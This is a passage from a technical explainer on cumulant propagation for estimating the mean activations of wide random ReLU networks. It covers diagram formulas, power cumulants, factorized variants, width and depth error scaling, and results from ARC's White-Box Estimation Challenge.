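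$$\kappa\big(\phi(Z_1), \ldots, \phi(Z_r)\big) = \sum_{k_1, \ldots, k_r \ge 0} \left( \prod_{v=1}^{r} \frac{\hat\phi^{(v)}_{k_v}}{k_v!} \right) \sum_{\text{diagrams}}\; \prod_{\text{blocks}} \kappa(\text{block}).$$

To draw a diagram, make a circle for each of the $r$ neurons and put $k_v$ dots in the circle of neuron $v$. Then divide all the dots into blocks. A block may take dots from several circles, and it contributes the joint cumulant of the neurons its dots belong to. A diagram counts if it meets two conditions:

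- The blocks link all the circles together.
- No block consists of just one dot, or of two dots from the same circle.

One diagram for the covariance of two activations has two dots in the circle of neuron 1 and one in the circle of neuron 2, with all three in a single block. It counts because it links the circles and its only block has three dots. It adds $\tfrac12\, \hat\phi_2^{(1)} \hat\phi_1^{(2)}\, \kappa(Z_1, Z_1, Z_2)$ to the covariance, a correction that covariance propagation leaves out.

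Suppose the circle of neuron 1 has three dots and the circle of neuron 2 has one. One of the three dots is joined to the dot in the other circle, and the remaining two form their own block. This diagram links the circles but is excluded because it has a block of two dots from the same circle. That block would contribute the variance of $Z_1$. The Hermite coefficients are averages over a Gaussian with that variance, so they already account for its effect, and including the diagram would count it twice.

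Diagrams with unlinked circles also drop out, because they are terms in the product of the two means, which a covariance subtracts. For example, if each circle has three dots and each set of three is its own block, the diagram gives $\kappa(Z_1,Z_1,Z_1)\,\kappa(Z_2,Z_2,Z_2)$ times some coefficients.

The covariance series of Wright and colleagues is the special case where the pre-activations are Gaussian. Every block with three or more dots then contributes zero, and the only blocks left are pairs that join one circle to the other. Both circles must therefore have the same number of dots, $k$, and these can be paired in $k!$ ways. Multiplying $k!$ by the two factors of $1/k!$ in the formula gives the single $1/k!$ in the series. The series starts at $k=1$ because circles without dots are not linked.

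With a single circle, the formula gives the mean of one activation. All blocks now need at least three dots, so the first terms are

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)] = \hat\phi_0 + \frac{\hat\phi_3\,\kappa_3}{3!} + \frac{\hat\phi_4\,\kappa_4}{4!} + \frac{\hat\phi_5\,\kappa_5}{5!} + \frac{\hat\phi_6\,(\kappa_6 + 10\kappa_3^2)}{6!} + \cdots$$

where $\kappa_m$ is the order-$m$ cumulant of $Z$ with itself. The term $\hat\phi_0$ is the Gaussian answer and the rest are corrections to it.

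Wu and colleagues prove the diagram formula for polynomial activation functions, where the sum is finite. For a ReLU, the sum has infinitely many terms, so the algorithm has to select which ones to keep.

### Which terms to keep

In a random network of large width $n$, the joint cumulants of different neurons' pre-activations are small. Covariances are typically of size $1/\sqrt n$, cumulants of three different neurons $1/n$, and cumulants of four $1/n^{3/2}$. Wu and colleagues prove upper bounds of this form, averaged over random weights, for polynomial activation functions.

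A diagram that joins two neurons by one pair gives a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, and one that joins them by two pairs gives a term of order $1/n$. Covariance propagation keeps only the single pair, so it uses only the leading term of the series. At $K=3$ the algorithm also keeps the double pair and the three-dot block $\kappa(Z_1,Z_1,Z_2)$, both of order $1/n$. Each increase in $K$ adds the diagrams that are smaller by another factor of $\sqrt n$.

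This reasoning fails when the same neuron appears more than once in the cumulant. Take the third cumulant of a single ReLU's output for a standard Gaussian input. All three circles in each diagram belong to the same neuron, so a pair between two circles contributes that neuron's variance, 1, instead of a small covariance. Terms with more pairs are therefore no longer smaller by powers of $n$. The formula gives 0.299 if we keep the diagrams with up to two pairs, 0.363 with up to three, and 0.315 with up to four. The true value is 0.326. The calculation does not depend on width, so making the network wider cannot reduce the error.

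The variance has the same problem. Cutting off its series after the leading term would make the standard deviation in the next layer about 14 percent too low at any width. An algorithm that cut off the diagram formula would carry errors like this from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that its error levels off as the width grows.

### Power cumulants

The first repair is to avoid repeated neurons altogether. A power cumulant is a joint cumulant of powers of different neurons' activations, such as $\kappa(X_i^2, X_j)$ with $i \neq j$. Ordinary cumulants with repeated neurons can be rewritten in terms of power cumulants. For example,

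$$\kappa(X_i, X_i) = \mathbb{E}[X_i^2] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]^2,$$

$$\kappa(X_i, X_i, X_j) = \mathrm{Cov}(X_i^2, X_j) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[X_i]\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j).$$

The square of a ReLU is also a function of the pre-activation and has its own Hermite coefficients, so the algorithm can apply the diagram formula to $\phi^2$ and $\phi$ instead of to two copies of $\phi$ for one neuron and a third $\phi$ for another. Each circle then belongs to a different neuron, so every pair between circles contributes a small covariance, and the algorithm can again truncate the formula safely. The Hermite coefficients of $\phi^2$ include all of the infinitely many terms that did not shrink, and they have closed formulas for the ReLU.

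For the third cumulant of a single neuron, this means computing the averages of $X$, $X^2$ and $X^3$, which are 0.399, 0.5 and 0.798 for a standard Gaussian input. Then

$$\kappa(X,X,X) = 0.798 - 3(0.5)(0.399) + 2(0.399)^3 = 0.326,$$

with no series to cut off. The separate treatment of variances in covariance propagation is the simplest case of this repair.

### The extra trace

The other repair concerns pre-activation cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times. These shrink more slowly with width than other cumulants of the same order. A fourth-order cumulant such as $\kappa(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j, Z_j)$ has a typical size of $1/n$, compared with $1/n^{3/2}$ for one with four different neurons.

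The target mean squared error at order $K$ is about $1/n^K$. At $K=3$, setting all fourth-order cumulants to zero would leave errors of size $1/n$, giving a squared error of $1/n^2$ instead of the target $1/n^3$. But tracking the whole fourth-order tensor would take as much computation as moving up to $K=4$.

It turns out that one extra number is enough. The weights are independent with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, so most of the terms in the matrix-multiplication formula have random signs and largely cancel. The terms that survive are those in which the weights pair up into squares. For $i \neq j$ this leaves approximately

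$$\kappa(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j, Z_j) \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^2 \sum_{a,b} \kappa(X_a, X_a, X_b, X_b),$$

and $\kappa(Z_i,Z_i,Z_i,Z_i)$ is about three times as large. The sum on the right, the full trace of the fourth-order tensor, is the same for all neurons. The algorithm carries this one total through each layer and uses it to approximate the fourth-order cumulants it needs. In doing so, it uses the products of the actual rows of $W$ instead of their averages over random weights.

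Only odd values of $K$ need the extra trace, because the neurons in a cumulant of order $K+1$ can all be paired only if $K+1$ is even. For $K=1$, the trace is the sum of the variances, and mean propagation already includes this correction as the single average variance $s^2$.

### Factorized and augmented versions

A third-order tensor has about $n^3$ entries, but the ones that arise here have a simpler structure. To see where it comes from, suppose the activations' third-order cumulants come only from covariances. The main diagram for three neurons joins neuron 1 to neuron 2 and neuron 2 to neuron 3, which gives

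$$\hat\phi_1^{(1)}\,\hat\phi_2^{(2)}\,\hat\phi_1^{(3)}\;\mathrm{Cov}(Z_1,Z_2)\;\mathrm{Cov}(Z_2,Z_3).$$

This depends only on entries of an $n \times n$ matrix, so there is no need to write out all $n^3$ products. Wu and colleagues instead store the tensor as three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $n$ rows and $J$ columns:

$$T_{abc} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} A_{aj}\,B_{bj}\,C_{cj}, \quad \text{averaged over the orderings of } a, b, c.$$

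Multiplying all three indices of $T$ by $W$ now only requires the products $WA$, $WB$ and $WC$, which take about $n^2 J$ operations. The activation function preserves this form. It rescales the old columns and adds a total of $6n$ new ones per layer for the third-order cumulants it creates. Since $J$ is proportional to $n$, each layer takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, as in covariance propagation, instead of $n^4$.

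For every $K \ge 3$, a similar factorization gives the same estimate as the basic version and reduces the number of FLOPs by a factor of $n$. But the list of columns grows with each layer, so the total number of FLOPs grows with the square of the depth. For $K=3$, the leading term in the FLOP count is $\tfrac73 n^4 L$ in the basic version and $30 n^3 L^2$ in the factorized version. With four hidden layers of width 256, the factorized version uses about a fifth as many FLOPs. At the same width, it stops saving FLOPs somewhere beyond twenty hidden layers.

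The augmented version uses more computation to improve accuracy. At $K=3$, it replaces the single fourth-order total with the $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are $\sum_j \kappa(X_a, X_b, X_j, X_j)$, which keeps more of the fourth-order information without storing the full tensor. This reduces the error by a constant factor but does not change the rate at which the error decreases with width.

For $K \ge 3$, the augmented version's FLOP count also has the same leading term as the basic version's, but lower-order terms can matter at practical widths. At $K=4$, the coefficient of the next term, $n^4$, is 3,083 in the augmented version and 224 in the basic one, so the augmented version needs about six times as many FLOPs at width 256. Wu and colleagues also combine the two modifications in a factorized augmented version.

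### The fourth cumulant in the two-neuron example

The last step of the two-neuron network applies a ReLU to $D = X_1 - X_2$, where $X_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $X_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. The Gaussian approximation gave 0.197, while the true value is 0.153. The first correction comes from the fourth cumulant.

The matrix-multiplication rule gives the fourth cumulant of $D$ from the joint cumulants of the two activations. Writing $\kappa_{1112}$ for $\kappa(X_1,X_1,X_1,X_2)$ and so on,

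$$\kappa_4(D) = \kappa_{1111} - 4\kappa_{1112} + 6\kappa_{1122} - 4\kappa_{1222} + \kappa_{2222}.$$

The exact values are $\kappa_{1111} = \kappa_{2222} = 0.2797$, $\kappa_{1112} = \kappa_{1222} = 0.1824$ and $\kappa_{1122} = 0.1730$, which give $\kappa_4(D) = 0.138$. The variance of $D$ is 0.245, and dividing $\kappa_4(D)$ by the square of this variance gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.3. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is zero for a Gaussian.

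Putting the ReLU's fourth Hermite coefficient, $-0.399/\sigma^3$, into the formula for the mean gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(D)] \approx 0.399\,\sigma\left(1 - \frac{\text{excess kurtosis}}{24}\right) = 0.197 \times \left(1 - \frac{2.31}{24}\right) = 0.178.$$

The correction removes just over 40 percent of the remaining error. It depends heavily on the joint cumulants. If we kept only the fourth cumulants of the individual neurons, $\kappa_4(D)$ would be 0.559, about four times too large, and the estimate would fall to 0.120.

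The formula has the same weakness as the 2022 algorithm. If the excess kurtosis exceeds 24, the estimated average of a ReLU is negative, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Adding higher-order terms helps little. Even with exact cumulants, including terms up to degree six leaves the estimate at 0.178, and including those of degree eight lowers it only to 0.172. The main cause is the corner of the ReLU at zero. Stopping the formula at degree four amounts to replacing the ReLU with a fourth-degree polynomial, which has no corner and equals 0.074 at zero, where the ReLU is 0. $D$ is exactly zero whenever both neurons are off, which happens for 37.5 percent of inputs. Those inputs add $0.375 \times 0.074 = 0.028$ to the estimate, slightly more than the whole remaining error of 0.026. Raising the polynomial's degree improves the fit at the corner only slowly.

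A wide layer avoids both difficulties. Hundreds of neurons are almost never all off at once, so the next layer's pre-activations are almost never exactly zero, and they are also much closer to Gaussian. In the second hidden layer of a random ReLU network of width $n$, a pre-activation's excess kurtosis is roughly $10/n$, or 0.04 at width 256. If the pre-activation has mean zero, the fourth-cumulant correction is then about 0.2 percent of the mean output, compared with nearly 10 percent in the example. Later corrections are smaller by further powers of the width, so they need not be small in a network of width two.

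For activation functions like the ReLU, Wu and colleagues expect the error from stopping at a given order to shrink as the width grows, but they do not expect the full series to converge at any fixed width. For a narrow network, raising $K$ can therefore make the estimate worse even though it takes more compute.

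## How accurate are the estimates on wide random networks?

For wide random networks with only a few hidden layers, cumulant propagation is much more accurate than sampling at the same number of FLOPs. Wu and colleagues prove that it outperforms sampling when the activation functions are polynomials and the width is large enough. On ReLU networks of width 256, they measured gains of about 10-fold to 1,000-fold in arithmetic operations, but their code is often slower than sampling in running time.

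### The two theorems

Both theorems concern networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. The user chooses an error tolerance $\varepsilon$, which may depend on the width, and the algorithm picks the maximum order $K$ to suit. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathbb{G}(\theta,\varepsilon)_i$ for the estimate of output $i$. Theorem 5.1 states that the basic version achieves

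$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\varepsilon)_i - \mathbb{E}_X[f(X)_i]\big)^2\Big] = O(\varepsilon^2) \quad\text{in time}\quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times this, as $n$ grows". Monte Carlo sampling takes the same order of time, so this result only shows that propagation keeps up. Theorem 5.2 is the one that beats sampling. If $\varepsilon^2 = O(1/n^2)$, the factorized version reaches the same error in time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, which is faster by a factor of $n$.

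The tolerance also must not shrink faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. This keeps $K$ bounded, which also bounds the constants hidden in the $O$, since they depend on $K$.

The running times follow from one fact about accuracy, which is that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of order $1/n^K$. The algorithm takes the smallest $K$ for which $1/n^K \le \varepsilon^2$. At fixed depth, the times then grow as follows:

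| Target mean squared error | $K$ | Sampling | Basic version | Factorized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 1 | $n^3$ | $n^2$ | same as basic |
| $1/n^2$ | 2 | $n^4$ | $n^3$ | same as basic |
| $1/n^3$ | 3 | $n^5$ | $n^4$ | $n^3$ |
| $1/n^4$ | 4 | $n^6$ | $n^5$ | $n^4$ |

The gains at these particular targets are larger than the theorems state, because the theorems must also cover the targets in between, where $K$ is rounded up. For example, a target slightly below $1/n^3$ requires $K=4$. Sampling still takes about $n^5$ operations, but the basic version now also takes $n^5$, and the factorized version takes $n^4$. Theorem 5.2 excludes targets between $1/n$ and $1/n^2$ because they require $K=2$, where factorizing saves nothing.

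The theorems give a rate of improvement but not the constants, so, as the Alignment Research Center points out, they guarantee nothing at any particular width. They also bound the error averaged over random weights, and the error for a single network could be larger. All the running times assume ordinary matrix multiplication, though methods such as Strassen's multiply large matrices in fewer operations.

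### Why the error falls with width

The central limit theorem supplies the basic idea. Each pre-activation is a sum of $n$ activations multiplied by weights of typical size $\sqrt{2/n}$. If the activations were independent, the order-$r$ cumulant of pre-activation $i$ would be

$$\kappa_r(Z_i) = \sum_{j=1}^n W_{ij}^r\, \kappa_r(X_j).$$

Each factor $W_{ij}^r$ is about $n^{-r/2}$ in size. When $r$ is odd, the factors have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is only about $\sqrt n$ times as large as one term. The third cumulant is therefore about $1/n$ and the fifth about $1/n^2$. Joint cumulants of $r$ different neurons also have random signs and scale the same way, so their squares are typically about $n^{1-r}$. When $r$ is even and all the weights belong to one neuron, every factor is positive, so the squared cumulant is larger, about $n^{2-r}$.

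The lowest-order cumulants that the algorithm drops have order $K+1$. Their typical square is $n^{1-(K+1)} = n^{-K}$, which matches the target. When $K$ is odd, the larger even-order cumulants would exceed this target, but the extra trace accounts for them.

Real activations are not independent, and much of the proof consists of showing that they are close enough to it. Wu and colleagues take any product of a layer's cumulants in which shared neurons link all the factors, sum it over all neurons, and prove that the total grows no faster than $n$. One such total is

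$$\sum_{a,b} \mathrm{Cov}(X_a, X_b)^2.$$

The sum has $n^2$ terms, and the squares of the $n$ variances alone add up to order $n$. The other terms must therefore average at most order $1/n$.

The proof of this bound goes layer by layer. The inputs have variance 1 and their other cumulants are all zero, so for them the sum above equals $n$. At a weight matrix, Wu and colleagues average over the random weights. Only the terms in which the weights pair up have a non-zero average, and each pair contributes a factor of $2/n$, which offsets the additional sums over neurons. After a polynomial activation function, each cumulant is a sum of finitely many linked products of the previous cumulants, so the bound still holds.

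A similar argument bounds the errors. Suppose the estimated cumulants in one layer have errors of order $n^{-K/2}$. The next weight matrix is independent of those errors, and mixing them with random weights leaves their order of magnitude unchanged. The activation function then produces a fixed number of error terms. Some are earlier errors multiplied by bounded quantities, and the rest come from truncating the diagram formula, which also adds an error of about $n^{-K/2}$. After any fixed number of layers, the error is therefore still of order $n^{-K/2}$, and its square is of order $n^{-K}$. The theorems assume a fixed depth because the constant factor may grow at every layer.

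Several steps of the proof require the activation function to be a polynomial. For a ReLU, the diagram formula has infinitely many terms, and a proof would have to show that all the dropped terms together are about as small as the largest of them. Wu and colleagues expect this to follow from the theory of Edgeworth expansions, which are series that correct the Gaussian approximation to a sum of many nearly independent variables. The ReLU's Hermite coefficients also grow without bound as a neuron's variance approaches zero. Neurons with such small variances should be very rare in a wide random network, where the variances cluster around a common value, but a proof has to control their effect on the average. Wu and colleagues believe that the theorems extend to any reasonable activation function that grows no faster than a polynomial, but the evidence on ReLU networks is so far experimental.

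### Measured accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested all four versions of the algorithm on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied $K$ from 1 to 4 and averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random seeds. They approximated the true answer by running each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs. This reference has a normalized mean squared error of about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, which is precise enough for most of these comparisons. At width 256, however, the theoretical error scale for $K=4$, $1/n^4$, is only about four times larger than the reference's error.

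At width 256, the two factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. A factor of 1,000 can mean either reaching the same error with a thousandth of the FLOPs or using the same FLOPs to get a thousandth of the squared error, which makes the typical error about 32 times smaller. With four hidden layers, the best versions stayed ahead of sampling over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and ARC acknowledges that its methods eventually break down.

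Some sampling methods are better than plain Monte Carlo, so Wu and colleagues also tried structured sampling with scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard way to generate partly random points that cover a space evenly. These points improved on plain Monte Carlo by a factor of 1 to 10. No practical number of points comes close to filling a 256-dimensional space, which probably limits the benefit of spreading them evenly.

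An outside check comes from a public contest that the Alignment Research Center set up for such estimators, with random networks of width 1,024 and 16 layers. In September 2026, a one-person team, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published its results from the contest's grader. Covariance propagation had a mean squared error of $3.93 \times 10^{-6}$. Adding the third cumulant lowered this to $4.46 \times 10^{-8}$, an 88-fold reduction for about 21 times as many FLOPs. Sampling would need 88 times as many. (The contest does not divide errors by the output variance, so these figures are not comparable with the normalized ones.)

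The contest multiplies each entry's error by the share of the FLOP budget it uses, counted as at least a tenth. By that score, 504aldo's estimator was about 200 times better than sampling, even when sampling used quasi-Monte Carlo and other refinements. The published factorized algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo's final version used a quarter of it, partly by compressing the cumulants from early layers and partly by using Strassen's matrix multiplication. 504aldo also halved the error by approximating much of the fourth-order information with one number per layer. Those numbers were fitted to eight sample networks, so this part of the gain comes less clearly from the weights alone.

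### How accuracy depends on width

Wu and colleagues measured errors that closely follow $1/n^K$ in wide networks with four hidden layers. Doubling the width $n$ then halves the mean squared error of mean propagation ($K=1$) and divides that of the $K=4$ version by 16. Monte Carlo's normalized error with $N$ samples stays at $1/N$ at any width.

Without power cumulants and the extra trace, the error levels off as the width grows. Wu and colleagues found that without these two components, the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling at width 256.

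The stripped-down version of mean propagation, for example, omits the trace and so does not track the variance. It assumes that every pre-activation has variance 1. The first layer's pre-activations actually have variance close to 2, because the weights have variance $2/n$ and the inputs have variance 1. Their average ReLU output is about 0.564, but the stripped-down version estimates 0.399. This 29 percent error does not shrink as the network gets wider.

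The estimates are poor on narrow networks, especially those with many layers, and a higher $K$ does not always help. In plots covering widths from 16 to 256, Wu and colleagues left out results with a normalized mean squared error above 10, meaning more than ten times the error of a single random run. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern only what happens as the width grows. Low-order methods can still work in small networks, and Wu and colleagues report that covariance propagation had a good mean squared error at widths as low as 8.

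### Other activation functions

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison at width 256 with the GELU and tanh, an S-shaped function whose output stays between $-1$ and 1. The results were qualitatively similar to the ReLU results, so the method does not depend on the ReLU's particular shape.

The test on tanh networks needed random biases to be meaningful. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, a network without biases reverses the sign of its output when the input changes sign, so its average output is exactly zero.

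Wu and colleagues computed the Hermite coefficients of both functions by numerical integration, evaluating each function at 100 chosen points. They concede that this is arguably a kind of sampling, but it samples a function of one variable and never involves running the network.

### FLOPs and running time

Propagation compares much less favourably with sampling in running time than in FLOPs. When Wu and colleagues timed their PyTorch code on Nvidia B200 GPUs, propagation still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse than expected from the FLOP counts. The Alignment Research Center says that its algorithms often lose to sampling in running time and that it made no serious attempt to optimize them for the hardware.

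Nearly all the FLOPs in both methods are in matrix multiplications or similar operations, which GPUs do very quickly. Propagation also has many small steps for the activation functions, which account for a small share of the FLOPs but take most of the running time because the code runs them inefficiently in Python.

The code also does more arithmetic than the reported counts include, because it computes every copy of a repeated cumulant, while Wu and colleagues count each distinct one only once. The FLOP comparison therefore applies to a more efficient program that they have not yet written. For the largest matrix multiplications in the basic version, the code performs about 2.6 times the reported FLOPs at $K=3$ and 6.4 times at $K=4$.

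Wu and colleagues expect better code to bring running times close to those implied by the FLOP counts, especially for wide networks. This is plausible, and 504aldo's experience gives it some support. The contest limits the time an entry spends outside the counted operations, and 504aldo's entry spent most of this time allocating memory for results. Reusing the same memory cut the time outside the counted operations from 0.331 to 0.170 seconds without changing the arithmetic. But the contest ranks entries by error and FLOPs, so it does not show whether an optimized version would also beat sampling in running time. With the code that Wu and colleagues have released, sampling may well be faster for networks with more than two hidden layers.

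## Why do the estimates get worse with depth?

Cumulant propagation loses accuracy in deep networks because every activation function creates new departures from the Gaussian, and later layers carry the old ones forward. For random ReLU networks of width $n$ and depth $L$, Wu and colleagues conjecture a mean squared error of about

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ is a constant for each maximum order $K$. At a fixed depth, this is the $1/n^K$ rate of the theorems. Monte Carlo sampling does not have this problem, because its normalized error is $1/N$ at any depth.

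At width 256, going from 4 to 32 layers raises $L/n$ from 1/64 to 1/8. Leaving out the constants, the predicted errors change as follows:

| $K$ | $(L/n)^K$ with 4 layers | $(L/n)^K$ with 32 layers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 8-fold |
| 2 | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 64-fold |
| 3 | 0.0000038 | 0.0020 | 512-fold |
| 4 | 0.00000006 | 0.00024 | 4,096-fold |

A 512-fold increase is enough to turn a large advantage over sampling into a large disadvantage. If $c_3 = 1$, for example, third-order propagation through four layers is as accurate as 262,144 random runs, and the factorized version takes about as much compute as 15,000 runs. With 32 layers, third-order propagation is only as accurate as 512 runs, while even the less compute-intensive of the two published versions takes about as much compute as 76,000.

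### How the errors build up

After each ReLU, the next weight matrix makes the values more Gaussian, but a departure of relative size about $1/n$ remains. If each of $L$ layers adds a similar amount and the later layers preserve it, the total departure is about $L/n$. This is a rough argument, but *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* uses the same ratio to measure how far a deep network is from an infinitely wide one.

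Departures from earlier layers persist. 504aldo used a third-order estimator that stores a separate contribution from each ReLU layer, and found that all of them matter at the last layer of a 16-layer network. Leaving out even one made the error about four times larger.

Errors in the means persist too. A random weight matrix whose entries have variance $2/n$ doubles the average squared error, and the ReLU then multiplies each neuron's error by the probability that the neuron is on. In the first layers this probability is about one half, so the ReLU cuts the doubled squared error to a quarter, and about half of the original remains after the layer. In deep layers, most neurons are on for nearly all inputs or for almost none, so the ReLU leaves about half of the errors unchanged and removes the rest. This offsets the doubling, and nearly all of the squared error remains. *A technique census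 of Phase 1*, an August 2026 survey of contest entrants' write-ups, reports that the entrant hyojun_kwon also concluded that a deep network neither damps nor amplifies these errors, so they accumulate.

The same entrant ran ARC's third-order code at increasing depths. The error grew 3.1-fold from 4 to 8 layers, 7.9-fold from 8 to 16, and 11.8-fold from 16 to 32. The growth rate therefore rose with depth, whereas the formula predicts an 8-fold increase at each doubling. The total increase was about 290-fold, which looks close to the predicted 512-fold.

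These figures also appear to be plain squared errors, not divided by the variance of one run, which shrinks with depth. In a very wide network, the average variance of an activation over inputs is about 0.32 after four layers. In an expanded edition of the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that another entrant, qi_zhang5, measured a variance of about 0.04 after 32 layers at width 256. Dividing by these variances would raise the increase from 290-fold to roughly 2,300-fold. The conjectured formula may therefore be too optimistic when $L/n$ is as large as 1/8.

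### A contest between propagation and sampling

In June 2026, ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to find methods that improve on ARC's own. ARC ran it with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, and 504aldo later entered it. Each entry is a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates every neuron's average activation for standard Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling.

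The grader compares the last layer's estimates with a reference from a very large sampling run. The score is the mean squared error times the share of the FLOP budget used, so lower is better. The share has a minimum, which AIcrowd lowered from a half to a tenth, so that useless estimates can't win by using little compute. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

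Under this rule, plain sampling gets about the same score at any share of the budget above the minimum, because halving the number of runs doubles the error and halves the multiplier. Dividing sampling's score by another method's score therefore shows how much better that method is for the same computation.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the width at 256, the depth at 32 and the budget at $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs per network. One run of the network takes $2 \times 256^2 \times 32$ FLOPs, or about 4.2 million, so the budget allows about 65,000 runs. Third-order propagation exceeds the budget. The basic version needs 1.2 times the budget and the factorized version 1.9 times, by the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' FLOP counts.

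AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

### The Kerdock design

One such variation replaces random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set of directions. It works because these networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles the output. skibidi toilet (2026), in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, uses this to split the average exactly into two factors:

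$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \mathbb{E}\|X\| \cdot \mathbb{E}[f(U)],$$

where $\|X\|$ is the length of the Gaussian input and $U$ is a random direction. The average length has a known formula and is about 15.98 at width 256. Only the average over directions remains to estimate.

The directions come from the Kerdock design, named after a family of error-correcting codes. It combines 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions with their opposites, which makes $129 \times 512 = 66{,}048$ directions. Any two unit vectors from different sets have an inner product of exactly $+1/16$ or $-1/16$, so they are within four degrees of perpendicular. Random directions can be closer together than this, and some partly duplicate each other.

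This spacing makes the average over the design exact for every polynomial of degree five or less. The fourth powers show how. Fix one direction $u$ in the design and add up $(u \cdot v)^4$ over all directions $v$:

- The direction itself and its opposite contribute 1 each.
- The other directions in the same set are perpendicular to $u$ and contribute nothing.
- The 65,536 directions in the other 128 sets contribute $(1/16)^4 = 1/65{,}536$ each, or 1 in total.

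The sum is 3, so the average is $3/66{,}048$. This equals the average of $(u \cdot v)^4$ over the whole sphere, $3/(256 \times 258)$. Opposite pairs also cancel every odd power, so the error comes only from the parts of the network's output with degree six or higher.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reports a mean squared error of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for plain sampling with the whole budget. At the ordinary price, running the network on 66,048 directions would slightly exceed the budget. With Strassen's matrix multiplication, the entry used only about 64 percent of it, which brought the score down to $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$, about four times better than plain sampling.

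Choosing a better fixed set of directions would gain little. According to jamesrahenry, the entrant kaileh57 modelled the 32-layer network as infinitely wide and proved that no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on the complete Kerdock design by more than about 0.02 percent, by the error measure in the proof. A method could still do better by adapting its directions or weights to the particular network.

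Like sampling, the design is also weak at estimating rare outputs, which is one reason a better score on averages is not enough for ARC. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC prefers "mechanistic" methods, which work from the network's structure, to methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

However, "mechanistic" has no formal definition, and structured sampling makes one harder to find. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the word with a measurable property. Random sampling's squared errors add up to infinity over all sample sizes, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$ grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which would let researchers or AI systems search for that property instead. An internal OpenAI model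 then found a counterexample. The property would not have been a reliable test anyway, because sampling at evenly spread points often gives a finite total too, without being mechanistic.

### Propagation at 32 layers

Entrants who stayed with propagation in Phase 1 mostly tried to control the accumulated error. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, pscamillo found that covariance propagation overestimates the final means by a nearly constant factor. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that multiplying the estimates by 0.992 cut the mean squared error about threefold. This made covariance propagation as accurate as third-order propagation with about 1/500 of the compute. The improvement from third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32. Nobody has derived the factor 0.992 from the equations, so for now it is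 a fitted correction.

Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, fitted a correction for each layer, calibrated on the path that the corrected estimates take through the network. Calibrating each layer on its own fails because errors from different layers partly cancel, and an isolated correction can disrupt that cancellation. The corrections reduced the error about 8-fold. Henry's *Phase 1 write-up* gives a mean squared error of $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$, which is still nine times that of sampling with the whole budget.

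Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, trained a propagation method on about half a million random networks. The method carries an $n \times n$ summary of the third-order cumulants because passing the full tensor through every layer would have exceeded the compute budget. Its most elaborate component, an attention mechanism meant to correct each layer, used 61 percent of the computation, but removing it changed the estimates only in the fifth significant digit.

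*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes the largest advance in propagation itself. The team's method keeps third-order propagation and adds a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. At each layer, it rebuilds the fourth-order information from at most four patterns that describe how the covariances respond to a disturbance, an idea from cosmology. It combines the patterns using a small matrix of fitted numbers and never forms the full tensor, which has $n^4$ entries.

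Team Puffi fitted those numbers on 160 networks and tested the method on 30 new ones. jamesrahenry gives the results:

- The mean squared error at layer 32 was 77 percent lower than with third-order propagation and 48 percent lower than with fourth-order propagation.
- The method used half of the contest's budget, while full fourth-order propagation would have needed about a hundred budgets.
- The error was still 7.9 times that of the Kerdock design on the same networks.

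In the team's measurements, error grew with depth roughly as $L^{2.7}$ for third-order propagation and $L^{4.1}$ for fourth-order, close to the conjectured $L^3$ and $L^4$. The compressed method's error grew as $L^{2.2}$, so its advantage over the published versions increases with depth. It also beat full fourth-order propagation, which suggests that adding another order at $L/n = 1/8$ is a poor use of computation, even if the budget allows it.

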